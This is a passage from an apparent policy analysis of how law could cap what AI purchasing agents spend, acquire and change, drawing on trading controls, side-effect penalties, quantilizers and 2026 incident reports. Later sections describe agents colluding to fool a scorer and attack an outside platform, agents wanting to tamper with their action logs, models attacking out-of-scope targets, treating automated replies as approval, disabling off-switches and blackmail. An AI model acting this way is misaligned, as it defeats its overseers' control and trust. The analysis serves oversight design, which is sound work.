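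So a regulator can enforce a duty to choose sensible limits, at least after an accident. Acting earlier proved harder. The Prudential Regulation Authority raised concerns about Citigroup's controls in April 2018 and repeated its criticism over the next four years. Citigroup reported progress and fixed most of the problems its internal reviews found, but its London desk still had no hard limit on the total value of an order, though its New York desk had had one since 2013.

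Eleven days after the accident, Citigroup added a $4 billion limit in London that would have blocked the entire $444 billion order. But $4 billion is about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so an order entered at ten times the intended size would pass. A hard limit has to leave room for the largest legitimate order, so smaller errors need another check.

### Small orders and combined exposure

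Citigroup's limit of $2 billion per stock let through 291 of the 349 stocks because each was below the limit, but together they were worth about $196 billion. A regulator in Dubai has said more generally that limits on single trades can miss combined exposure.

Firms may also split orders to fit a limit. In May 2018 an exchange rejected a Citigroup order to buy 3.5 million shares because it exceeded the €20 million maximum. Staff divided it into two orders and sent those instead. Only the first arrived before the auction closed, and staff had missed the rejection of a matching sell order, so Citigroup pushed up the price and lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit applied to single orders, and staff split the order because that was the ordinary way to trade more, not to cheat.

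The American rule does require a total limit for each customer, but the SEC's staff say that a broker needs to count only orders in securities that go to exchanges and similar trading systems. A customer could therefore use up a $5 million limit on shares and take on more risk through futures. The purchasing agent's cap would have a similar gap if it covered parts but not the storage, insurance and transport contracts that come with them.

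### Do the rules prevent accidents?

The two cases can't show how often controls work, because regulators publish notices about failures and rarely about orders that the controls blocked. Even if the number of trading errors had fallen since 2011, it would be hard to tell whether the controls were responsible, because American regulators and exchanges introduced other safeguards in the same period, including automatic pauses in the trading of single stocks.

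The cases show that hard limits can block bad orders when a firm connects them to its order system, but that having a rule doesn't ensure that firms connect them. Neither case tests the gatekeeper model at its best, because Knight and Citigroup were both checking orders that their own staff or software had created. No separate broker checked those orders before they reached the market.

### How far the comparison holds

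The purchasing agent lacks most of what makes trading controls practical. It can reach a supplier through a website, an email or another agent, and no single firm has to approve all of these. A share order has fixed fields for the product, price and quantity, while an email to a supplier might contain a promise anywhere in its text. A price collar needs a market price, which a custom-made gearbox doesn't have. A trader can usually cancel an unfilled order at once, but when the agent tries to cancel a purchase, the supplier may already have cut the steel for it.

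The manufacturer could close part of this gap by creating its own gateway. It could tell suppliers that it will pay only for orders with a number issued by its purchasing system. Every valid order would then pass through one place in a standard form. For a part with no market price, the system could compare the quote with what the manufacturer paid last time.

This works for purchasing because the agent's important actions mostly end in an order. It would be much less useful for an agent that answers customers' complaints or edits a company's website. Those actions have no price or quantity to add up, and a limit on the number of messages would count a defamatory reply the same as a polite one.

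Trading rules also don't have to define an AI agent. The American controls apply to every order, including one that a person types. The FCA uses a definition of algorithmic trading that covers any algorithm that decides matters such as an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that traded shares would therefore fall under both sets of rules without a new law. A law on ordinary purchasing could hardly copy the American approach, since it would also cover routine orders that people place, such as an office manager's order for printer paper.

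The trading controls described here restrict losses and disruption, but not how much profit a firm may seek. An algorithm can be programmed to maximize profit and still comply, as long as each order and the running total stay within the limits.

### What to add to the purchasing agent's controls

Several features of the trading rules would still improve the earlier clauses. An invented addition could read:

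> 1. The control shall check each order after the last piece of software that can create, split or change it, and before the order reaches a supplier.
> 2. The deployer shall limit the value of each order and the total value of orders in any 24 hours.
> 3. The deployer shall record its reasons for each limit, together with its largest order and largest daily total in the previous 12 months. A temporary increase shall lapse after 30 days unless a named person renews it.
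> 4. The control shall release a blocked order only if two named people, at least one of whom does not work in purchasing, approve that order.
> 5. Each year the deployer shall submit test orders above every limit, through every route its agents can use. A director shall certify the results.
> 6. The market surveillance authority may inspect these records and results, order the deployer to lower a limit that it cannot justify, and fine a deployer that breaches paragraphs 1 to 5.

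Paragraph 1 addresses Knight's mistake. If the purchasing agent sends one request to a helper and the helper turns it into 50 orders, a control that checks only the original request will miss them. The daily limit in paragraph 2 gives people time to notice a fault. With a limit of $10,000 a day, the agent would need at least four days to waste its $50,000, instead of a few seconds.

If the manufacturer's largest order last year was $12,000, it could easily justify a single-order limit of $15,000 but would struggle to justify $50,000. Paragraph 6 lets the authority object to a limit before anything goes wrong, although its inspectors would need some knowledge of factory purchasing to do this well.

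The certificate in paragraph 5 depends on test results, so a director can't rely only on a belief that the controls work. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that oversees US brokers, also treats periodic tests as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. A test would probably have revealed that Knight's $2 million limit blocked nothing. It might not have revealed that Citigroup had no limit on total value, because a firm can test only the limits it has set.

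Paragraph 4 would burden a small workshop where the owner does all the buying. A legislator could let such a firm use its accountant as the other person, or require the owner to wait an hour before releasing the order. Either would have helped at Citigroup, where the trader went from the first warning to live orders in less than a minute.

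## Can a rule cap what an agent acquires or changes?

A law can cap what an agent acquires if the cap applies to things that someone other than the agent records, such as stock, logins and signed contracts. Capping everything an agent changes is much harder, because an inspector would have to work out what would have happened without the agent.

Suppose the manufacturer gives a second agent $5,000 to trade in surplus parts. The agent buys some motors, resells them at a profit and buys more. Suppliers start selling to it on credit. After a year it controls $400,000 of parts, $100,000 in accounts on trading sites, and contracts for $1.5 million of future deliveries. It has never used more than $5,000 of the manufacturer's money. An input budget limits the $5,000, whereas an effects-based rule would limit the $2 million total.

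Legally, all of this belongs to the manufacturer, since software can't own property. Here, an agent "controls" something if it can use, sell or direct it. Debt may have financed much of the $2 million. If the manufacturer owes suppliers $1.9 million, the trading business is worth only $100,000, but its agent still decides where $2 million of parts and money goes. A limit on control should therefore count assets without subtracting debts.

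### Means, outcomes and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. Technology-based rules prescribe the means, such as a particular device or procedure. Performance-based rules prescribe an outcome and let the firm decide how to reach it. Management-based rules require the firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them.

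A rule on means could ban the trading agent from buying on credit. A rule on outcomes could ban it from ever controlling more than $100,000. A rule on management could require the manufacturer to identify every way its agent might acquire assets, choose a limit for each and check that the limits work.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that rules on means suit industries where firms are alike and their technology is stable. Rules on outcomes work when the government can cheaply measure the result, or something closely correlated with it. When firms differ and results are hard to measure, management-based rules may be the best option. For example, American meat inspectors couldn't detect microbes on carcasses by sight or smell, so regulators made each plant find the points where contamination could occur and set its own limit at each.

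The risk is that a firm writes a good plan and doesn't follow it. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out their plans. A similar law on agents would let the manufacturer write down a $100,000 cap and ignore it.

Companies that deploy agents differ greatly and their software changes every few months, so a detailed rule on means would soon be out of date. Outcome rules are more promising for stock and contracts, which are easy to count. A management rule could cover effects that are harder to count, such as a supplier's growing dependence on the agent's orders.

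### What could a rule count?

| What the agent acquires or affects | Unit | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Dollars, at the price paid | Warehouse counts, bank statements | Gifts and bargains |
| Credentials | Logins, and the operations each permits | Access records, suppliers' lists of active logins | One powerful login can matter more than fifty weak ones |
| Computing | Processor-hours rented or reserved | Cloud providers' bills | Free or borrowed capacity |
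| Data access | Records the agent can open | Database permissions and query logs | Copies stored elsewhere |
| Contractual control | Dollars committed, and share of a supplier's output | Signed contracts, suppliers' order books | Informal promises |
| Copies of the agent | Running processes and scheduled jobs | Platform logs | Copies on other platforms |
| Persons affected | People or firms the agent contacts, or whose records it changes | Message and order logs | Rival buyers it never contacts |

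These units can't be combined into a single total, because nobody can say how many bearings equal one login. A law would need a separate cap for each unit. The agent could respond to a cap on stock by seeking more contracts, so omitting a cap matters more than setting one slightly too high.

Credentials are the hardest item in the table to count well. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) instead count the outcomes an agent's permissions allow. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder, and checked which were possible under 13 configurations of three coding agents. They also counted how many participants had to act together to produce each outcome.

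In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 599 outcomes were possible with full access and 597 in the modes that require approval. But the share that the agent could bring about alone rose from 53% in the approval modes to 100% with full access. A cap on the number of possible outcomes would hardly have distinguished the modes, so a law would also have to limit what the agent can do alone.

The number of helper agents also needs a separate limit. When Codex starts a helper agent, the helper gets the same authority as the original agent, which keeps all of its own. A hundred helpers could therefore place a hundred orders at once without adding anything to the list of possible outcomes. The list also gives every outcome the same weight. A purchasing agent would need its own list.

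### How researchers measure side effects

Researchers developed the idea of penalising an agent's effects using much simpler agents, which move around a small grid and earn a reward for completing a task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty from that reward when the agent disrupts its surroundings. A penalty based only on whether the agent can still restore the original situation would be the same for breaking one vase or a hundred, because neither can be undone.

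Relative reachability instead measures how many situations the agent has put out of reach. Let *R*(*x*; *z*) be how easily the agent can get from situation *x* to situation *z*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *s* is the current situation, *s*′ is the baseline for comparison and there are *N* possible situations, the penalty is

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*z*</sub> max(*R*(*s*′; *z*) − *R*(*s*; *z*), 0).

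The penalty is the average loss of reachability. It does not count gains, so an agent that obtained a second warehouse without closing off any other option would receive no penalty.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, penalises gains as well as losses. The designer gives the agent some extra goals besides its task. For each one, the agent estimates how well it could do if it took an action now and pursued that goal afterwards. It compares this with how well it could do if it first did nothing. The penalty for action *a* in situation *s* is the sum of the differences, whether up or down:

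Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)|

*Q<sub>i</sub>* is the estimate for extra goal *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then chooses actions by their adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) ÷ Scale(*s*)

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the task. Scale(*s*) is the sum of the estimates for doing nothing, which keeps the penalty from depending on the units. The designer chooses λ, and a higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

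Suppose the purchasing agent can order 30 days' supply of bearings or sign an exclusive contract with the supplier. With invented numbers and λ = 1, the calculation is:

| | Do nothing | Order 30 days' supply | Sign the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra goal: hold many bearings | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Extra goal: keep money available | 20 | 18 | 8 |
| Extra goal: decide who gets the supplier's output | 10 | 10 | 26 |
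| Penalty | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| Penalty ÷ 40 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reward for the task | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Adjusted reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The contract serves the task slightly better, but it changes so much else that the agent places the ordinary order instead. If λ were below 0.25, the agent would sign the contract.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. In their grid tests, five random extra goals were enough to prevent a side effect that nobody had described to the agent. But the agent never reached its own goal when the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1.

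No manufacturer could calculate these values for a real supply chain. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the method to language-model agents. It replaces the values with scores from several reviewers, which can be smaller AI models, and adjusts the strength of the penalty as errors appear. A statute couldn't sensibly prescribe either version, but it could still adopt the principle of counting what an agent gains, even when the gain costs nothing.

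### Tests on language-model agents

More recent tests compare an agent's actions with a written baseline. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven AI models as administrators of a Linux computer. It defined the minimum access and resources each task needed, then checked whether the agent acquired more. In one task, the agent had to create a user who could only read log files. If it also gave itself unrestricted control of the computer, that counted as power-seeking.

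Across 2,800 tasks, the corrected rate of power-seeking was between 0% and about 5% for each model. This suggests models rarely take extra power on short technical jobs. It is weaker evidence about an agent that trades for a year, because the models did only ten tasks in a row and had no suppliers to offer them credit.

Azarm and colleagues used AI judges to decide whether each action went beyond the task. The judges flagged too many actions, so the researchers had to correct the results using human ratings. They acknowledge that the judges were sometimes unsure what a task required. A mandate that states the permitted amounts in advance would remove some of this doubt.

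*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a program instead of an AI judge to check what agents change. Each of its 201 office tasks lists the permitted changes to emails, calendars and support tickets, and the program counts any other change as a violation. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting and it cancels the whole series, the program records a violation even though the agent cancelled the requested meeting.

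In one test, eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, because the test treats any change an agent makes before asking for clarification as unauthorised. When requests were clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The test also counts a harmless extra comment the same as a confidential email sent to the wrong customer. An inspector could use such a count to find agents that need attention, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do.

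*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) instead suggests limiting the agent itself. Signals inside the model would be used to measure how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues goals, and regulators could then set maximum levels. Boddy and Joseph haven't yet tested whether those signals work, and these traits are much harder to measure than warehouse stock.

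### Compared with what?

An effect is a difference from some baseline, so a rule that limits an agent's effects needs to specify the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show how three obvious choices of baseline can go wrong.

One baseline for measuring an agent's changes is the situation when it started. In one grid world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent penalized for any irreversible change since the start takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it. A purchasing agent under a similar rule might try to stop a buyer from closing an old supplier account.

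Another possible baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In this test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. It then puts the vase back to get closer to the baseline, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Similarly, the purchasing agent could prevent a shortage and then sell the parts, because the shelves would have been empty if it had never acted.

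The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It removes both incentives, but a law that used it would also have to measure the combined effect of the agent's actions. Each of twenty contracts might make little difference compared with not signing it, yet together they could tie up a supplier's whole output.

A court would struggle to make any of these comparisons with an imagined world. A limit on what an agent controls at any one time avoids most of the problem. An inspector can count $90,000 of parts without deciding how many the factory would have bought otherwise. The limit should include any stock the agent took over on its first day, because the agent controls those parts too.

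### Several agents, late effects and large tasks

It is difficult to determine which agent caused a result when several contributed to it. Suppose rival buyers run short of bearings whenever the agents' combined orders exceed $50,000 a month. If two agents each order $30,000, removing either order would end the shortage, so each agent caused it. If three agents each order $30,000, removing any one order still leaves $60,000 of orders and a shortage, so by the same test none of the agents caused it.

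If all three belong to the manufacturer, the law can add their orders together, but if they belong to different companies, there may be nobody able to act. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach". They say controls depend increasingly on shared rules and public infrastructure as agents interact across organisations. Holdings are easier to attribute than shortages, because each contract names the company that signed it.

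Delay causes a different kind of error. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down in two steps unless it disables the off-switch. If the agent compares only the next step, disabling the switch looks minor, because the agent would still be running after one step of doing nothing. With their test settings, the penalty is 1, but it would be 250 if the agent compared disabling the switch with being shut down. Both Turner's and Krakovna's teams address this by projecting the consequences several steps ahead.

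A law can extend the budget clause's rule on orders to contracts by counting the whole commitment on the day the agent signs. If a three-year contract costs $4,000 a month and the manufacturer can't end it early, it counts as $144,000 at once. An option to buy a warehouse should also count at the warehouse's full price. Otherwise, an agent could hold options on ten warehouses and appear to control nothing.

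Some useful tasks need large effects. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. A low cap on people affected or assets acquired would prevent a manufacturer from using an agent to recall a faulty product from 40,000 customers or equip a new factory. Krakovna and colleagues' method lets a large enough reward outweigh the penalty for an effect. A legal rule could let a person approve a higher limit for one task and a fixed period.

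### Two laws that cap holdings

American law already limits how much of some commodities a speculator may hold through futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sets federal limits for 25 main contracts, covering farm products, metals and energy. As a delivery date approaches, the limit cannot exceed a quarter of the estimated supply available for delivery. These limits are meant to prevent one trader from cornering the market.

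The Commission's aggregation rule adds together all accounts whose trading a person controls, and generally those in which they own 10% or more. It treats traders who act under an agreement as one person, even if the agreement is unwritten. Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts. A trader holds 400, owns 30% of a firm that holds 500, and cooperates with someone who holds 200. The total is 1,100, which is over the limit even though no single account holds more than 500.

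Position limits have exemptions for companies that trade independently of their owners, and for businesses that use futures to reduce a commercial risk. A cereal maker that needs a lot of corn can therefore hold more corn futures than a speculator can. The second exemption is a useful model for agents whose tasks need large effects, because it depends on a need that the business can document. Economists disagree about how well position limits prevent manipulation, but compliance is fairly easy to check.

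The other precedent is the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, which stops a banking group from buying a bank in another state if the purchase would give it more than 10% of all insured deposits in the United States. The Act counts the deposits of every bank in the group. It doesn't stop a group from passing 10% by attracting more customers, and it exempts purchases of failing banks. JPMorgan Chase was already above 10% when it bought First Republic, a failed bank, in 2023.

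Both limits are measurable because they use standard units and someone other than the holder checks the amounts. Brokers report large futures positions to the Commission every day, and American banks report their deposits to regulators every quarter. Regulators also know the total, so they can calculate each holder's share. The deposit cap is particularly easy to enforce because it applies when a bank asks permission to buy another bank.

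A parts market has no such reporting system. The manufacturer knows how many bearings it holds but not how many exist, and only the supplier knows how many it makes each month. For most parts, a legislator would have to cap dollars or quantities instead of market share. If an agent's contracts bind the manufacturer only once its order system approves them, that approval is a convenient time to check the cap, as it is in a bank merger.

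### An acquisition clause for the purchasing agent

> The deployer shall record in the mandate a limit on how much of each of the following its purchasing agents may together control at any one time: stock; commitments under contracts; money in accounts; credentials, with the operations each permits; computing capacity; records about identifiable people; and copies and helper agents. It shall also record how many people and firms they may contact in 30 consecutive days. An agent controls anything that it, or any agent it starts or instructs, can use, sell, transfer or direct. Debts do not reduce the total. Stock counts at the price paid or the usual price on the day of purchase, whichever is higher. A contract counts in full when an agent signs it, up to the earliest date on which the deployer can end it without charge. An option counts as if the agent had used it. The totals shall include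 the agents of every company under common control with the deployer, and of anyone with whom it has agreed to coordinate purchases. A control that no agent can alter shall reject any acquisition or contact that would exceed a limit. It shall also reject any order that would give the deployer more than 20% of a supplier's monthly output of a part, unless a named person has approved that order. The deployer shall obtain the output figure from the supplier in writing. Each month the deployer shall compare the totals with warehouse counts, bank statements, and the records of its suppliers and platforms. If it finds a holding above a limit, a named person, not the agent, shall decide how to dispose of it. A director may approve higher limits for one specified task until a specified date, and shall record why the task needs them. The market surveillance authority may inspect the deployer's records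 under this rule, obtain suppliers' records, order the deployer to reduce a holding, and fine a deployer that breaches any requirement above. The deployer shall keep its records under this rule for two years.

The manufacturer might enter limits of $60,000 of stock, $30,000 of contracts, 12 supplier logins and three helpers. It could enter zero for money in accounts, because the purchasing agent pays from the manufacturer's account and has no reason to hold any. If the trading agent had worked under the same mandate, both agents would have shared these limits, and the control would have stopped the trading agent's growth long before $2 million.

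Paragraph 3 uses the price on the day of purchase so that a later price rise doesn't put the manufacturer in breach. If a shortage doubled the value of its bearings, a limit based on current prices could force it to sell parts it was about to need. Because the limit counts the usual price, it also covers gifts and unusually cheap purchases.

Paragraph 6 leaves the decision to a person because of the vase problem. Otherwise, an agent that had exceeded its limit could cancel useful contracts the day before an inspection and sign them again afterwards. An inspector could also ask the manufacturer's suppliers for lists of its contracts and logins on a random date, and compare them with the recorded totals.

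The limit of 20% of a supplier's monthly output protects other buyers even when the agent's spending is within budget. If a small supplier makes $60,000 of bearings a month, the purchasing agent could buy only $12,000 of them without approval, instead of spending its whole $50,000 budget there. But the supplier may refuse to reveal its output, or exaggerate it to win a larger order. Five unrelated manufacturers could also each buy 20% and leave nothing for a sixth, even though all five complied with the limit.

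The clause also counts only what an agent can use or direct, so its totals would exclude bearings that a supplier reserves for the manufacturer as a favour.

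## Does any of these limits capture ambition itself?

None of these limits captures ambition, which is about what the purchasing agent would do if it had more freedom. A budget, a parts list or an end date only restricts the freedom it has now. That may be enough for most factory purchasing, because a working cap limits the damage from an ambitious agent as much as from a modest one. The limits are less reassuring when an agent looks for gaps in them, as agents with narrow tasks did on a large scale in 2026.

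### Two agents under one cap

Suppose two factories run purchasing agents under the same mandate, with a cap of $50,000 a month. Once either agent has spent $38,000, it has a 97% chance of keeping every part at its stock target. The satisficing agent accepts any chance above 95%, so it stops spending. The maximising agent can't order more than 30 days' supply, so it raises the chance to 99.5% by spending the remaining $12,000 on express delivery and on more expensive parts from the most reliable approved suppliers.

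Both agents comply with every clause drafted so far. The maximising agent may not even be wasteful. Its extra $12,000 of spending lowers the chance of a shortage by 2.5 percentage points. That is worth paying if a shortage would cost the factory more than $480,000, and a careful human buyer might do the same.

The agents differ in what they do when the cap rises. With invented figures:

| Monthly cap | Satisficing agent | Maximising agent |
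|---|---|---|
| $38,000 | Spends $38,000 for 97% | Spends $38,000 for 97% |
| $50,000 | Spends $38,000 for 97% | Spends $50,000 for 99.5% |
| $80,000 | Spends $38,000 for 97% | Spends $80,000 for 99.7% |

The last $30,000 lowers the chance of a shortage by 0.2 percentage points, so spending it makes sense only if a shortage would cost more than $15 million. An inspector who sees only the payment records can't tell how an agent would behave under another cap. For example, an agent that spends its whole budget every month might be a maximiser, or it might have a tight budget.

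### Why a satisficing agent may still choose an extreme plan

Let *A* be the set of plans open to an agent, and let *U*(*a*) be the expected score of plan *a*, which here is the chance of meeting the stock target. A maximiser chooses the plan with the highest *U*(*a*). A satisficer with threshold *t* may choose any plan in the set

*S<sub>t</sub>* = {*a* ∈ *A* : *U*(*a*) ≥ *t*}.

This definition does not favour the mildest plan in the set. At a 95% threshold, the set includes the $38,000 plan, but it may also include an exclusive contract that leaves rival buyers short. If the agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds, the outcome depends on where it starts looking. It could also hand the whole job to a maximising helper, since that would meet the threshold too.

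A high threshold makes this worse. If a manager demands a 99.9% chance, every ordinary plan may fall short, leaving only extreme ones. A law that required agents to satisfice would therefore also have to control the threshold and the permitted plans.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different design called a quantilizer. *New paper* (MIRI, 2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the better plans that an ordinary person might have chosen.

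The designer starts with a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each plan if, say, the factory's human buyers were choosing. The agent ranks the plans by *U*(*a*) and keeps the best ones until their combined probability reaches a fraction *q*. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to γ. Leaving aside ties at the boundary, the probability of choosing plan *a* is

*Q<sub>q</sub>*(*a*) = γ(*a*) ÷ *q* if *a* is among the plans it kept, and 0 otherwise.

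No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among the human buyers. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, it follows that

E<sub>*Q<sub>q</sub>*</sub>[*c*] = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *Q<sub>q</sub>*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ<sub>*a*</sub> γ(*a*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) E<sub>γ</sub>[*c*].

Suppose the human buyers' plans harm outsiders by $200 a month on average. A quantilizer that draws from the best 10% of plans (*q* = 0.1) then causes at most $2,000 of expected harm a month. If the human buyers sign an exclusive contract in one month out of 1,000, the quantilizer does so in at most one month out of 100. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, the bound holds even for harms that nobody thought of in advance.

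A legislator could turn this into a procedure. The manufacturer would have a model imitate its past buyers and draft 100 monthly plans, then rank the plans and pick one of the best ten at random. An inspector could check the drafts and the random selection.

However, the guarantee depends on harmful choices being rare in the base distribution. If the drafting model proposes an exclusive contract half the time, a factor of ten places no limit on how often the agent chooses one. The factor also grows when a harm requires several choices in a row. If the manufacturer draws a new plan each month, a harm that depends on one particular sequence of three plans can become 1,000 times as likely as it was among human buyers. As *q* shrinks, the agent also behaves more like a maximiser.

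### Can the law limit harm and ignore ambition?

A speed limit applies to drivers whether or not they want to go faster. The law could likewise limit the harm an agent can do and its opportunities to do it, without regulating its preferences. Boddy and Joseph cite an article by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin whose title describes AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". If the two purchasing agents can each lose at most $50,000, it is hard to see why an inspector should care which one would like to spend more.

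This seems right for most purchasing, but it assumes that the control has no gaps. If it has gaps, a more persistent agent requires a better control, because it is more likely to find them. For example, if one in 10,000 of the actions an agent might try gets past the control, an agent that tries 100 actions at random has about a 1% chance of finding the gap, while one that tries 50,000 has a chance of more than 99%.

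The reply also fails when a regulator sets a limit with spare room and expects few agents to use it. Suppose 200 factories share suppliers that can deliver $8 million of parts a month, and each factory has a $50,000 cap to allow for emergencies. If every agent stops at $38,000, orders total $7.6 million and every factory gets its parts. If every agent spends up to its cap, orders total $10 million and some factories go short, although no agent has exceeded its cap.

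Finally, the law can cap only what someone thought to measure. An ambitious agent is more likely to find a method that no limit covers, as Claude did when it turned to blackmail in Anthropic's simulated company.

### Agents that went beyond bounded tasks in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that each had one task from ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can exploit security flaws, and were each supposed to work alone in a closed environment.

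About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unintentionally impossible tasks, and their main purpose was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat and because they were inclined to help their "peers".

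Each of these agents needed only a pass mark, which is about as bounded as a goal can be and didn't require unlimited money or power. But where a task was impossible, no legitimate plan could reach the threshold, so the set *S<sub>t</sub>* contained only illegitimate ones. A purchasing agent could face the same situation if a supplier stopped making a part but the mandate still required 30 days' supply.

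Separate budgets did little to contain the group. Some agents with little budget left gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data expressed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, which is a good reason to keep logs where agents can't reach them.

In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the main model involved was what the investigators call the "highly-persistent internal model". GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. This is some evidence that disposition matters, although the share also depends on how many agents ran on each model. OpenAI could redact confidential information from the report, but the investigators say any important redactions are marked.

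The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then tested whether GPT-6 Astra would behave similarly. Its simulation, which put no real system at risk, gave the model a hard cyber-security challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block cyber-attacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the task's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

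OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports AISI results in which Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The drop supports the duty of minimum specificity in the task-scope clause, but the two remaining cases show why a written scope also needs a control to back it up.

Astra often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had reasoned that a person probably hadn't written the reply. The approval clause would prevent this for purchases, because only a named person could release an order.

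Astra frequently considered that its environment might be a simulation, so it might have behaved differently with real targets. But in a separate test on the live internet, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI explains that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools. The manufacturer would make the same mistake if it told its agent to use only approved suppliers but let it reach any website.

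These were mostly difficult hacking tasks, and an agent told to order bearings has less opportunity to act this way and gets less skill to draw on from its instructions. But the cases show that a modest task doesn't guarantee modest methods. METR wants AI companies to investigate what "motives" drove such incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A company that only repairs the gap an agent used won't know whether the agent would look for another.

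### A ceiling on measured agency

The ceilings that Boddy and Joseph propose, mentioned earlier, would apply to three dimensions of an agent's disposition:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently the system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks;
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking;
- goal persistence, or how doggedly it adapts its approach and carries on when it meets obstacles.

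To measure persistence, a researcher would record the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it works through scenarios that do and don't involve persistence. A simple statistical tool called a linear probe would learn which direction in those numbers goes with persistence. The researcher could then lower the trait by changing the activity *h* at selected layers of the model:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*,

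where *v* is the direction and α sets how far to push, with a negative value to reduce persistence. A second probe would measure the result, and the system would adjust α until the score reached its target on a scale from −1 to 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders".

A regulator could require a low setting for agents in sensitive fields and ban any agent above a hard ceiling. Insurers could charge more for higher scores. Boddy and Joseph see an advantage in examining a model's internal activity over watching what it does, because that activity might reveal intentions that its output hides. This would be valuable if it worked, because OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less revealing than that of earlier models. OpenAI lists monitoring of internal activity among the alternatives it is investigating.

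The evidence is thin, though, because Boddy and Joseph haven't tested the sliders. They rely on earlier work in which probes found and changed what a chatbot had inferred about its user, such as the user's age and education. A model's guess about a user's age is much simpler to find than its tendency to persist over weeks of work, and that tendency may not lie along a single direction.

Even accurate scores on all three dimensions would not measure ambition, which is whether an agent seeks more once it has enough. A satisficing purchasing agent that keeps trying suppliers until it has 30 days' supply is persistent, and a low ceiling on persistence might make it give up when a website is down. A maximising agent that asks a buyer about every order scores low on independence but still tries to spend the whole $50,000.

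A ceiling would also be easy to get around. The unit is one standard deviation of the probe's score on a chosen set of scenarios, so a developer that chose the scenarios could influence the score. If a developer trained the model to score low, the model might keep the behaviour while the probe no longer detected it. Persistence can also come from outside the model, since a program that prompts an agent with its goal every 30 minutes can keep it working for months even if the model alone would soon stop.

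### A pass mark for staying within scope

The alternative is to put the agent in test situations and count how often it exceeds its scope. OpenAI has already held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI chose that standard itself and could have released the model anyway, whereas a law would set the test and the pass mark.

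OpenAI's system card includes a test close to the purchasing agent's work. It placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, where they could make purchases nobody had authorised. These are the rates of unauthorised transactions:

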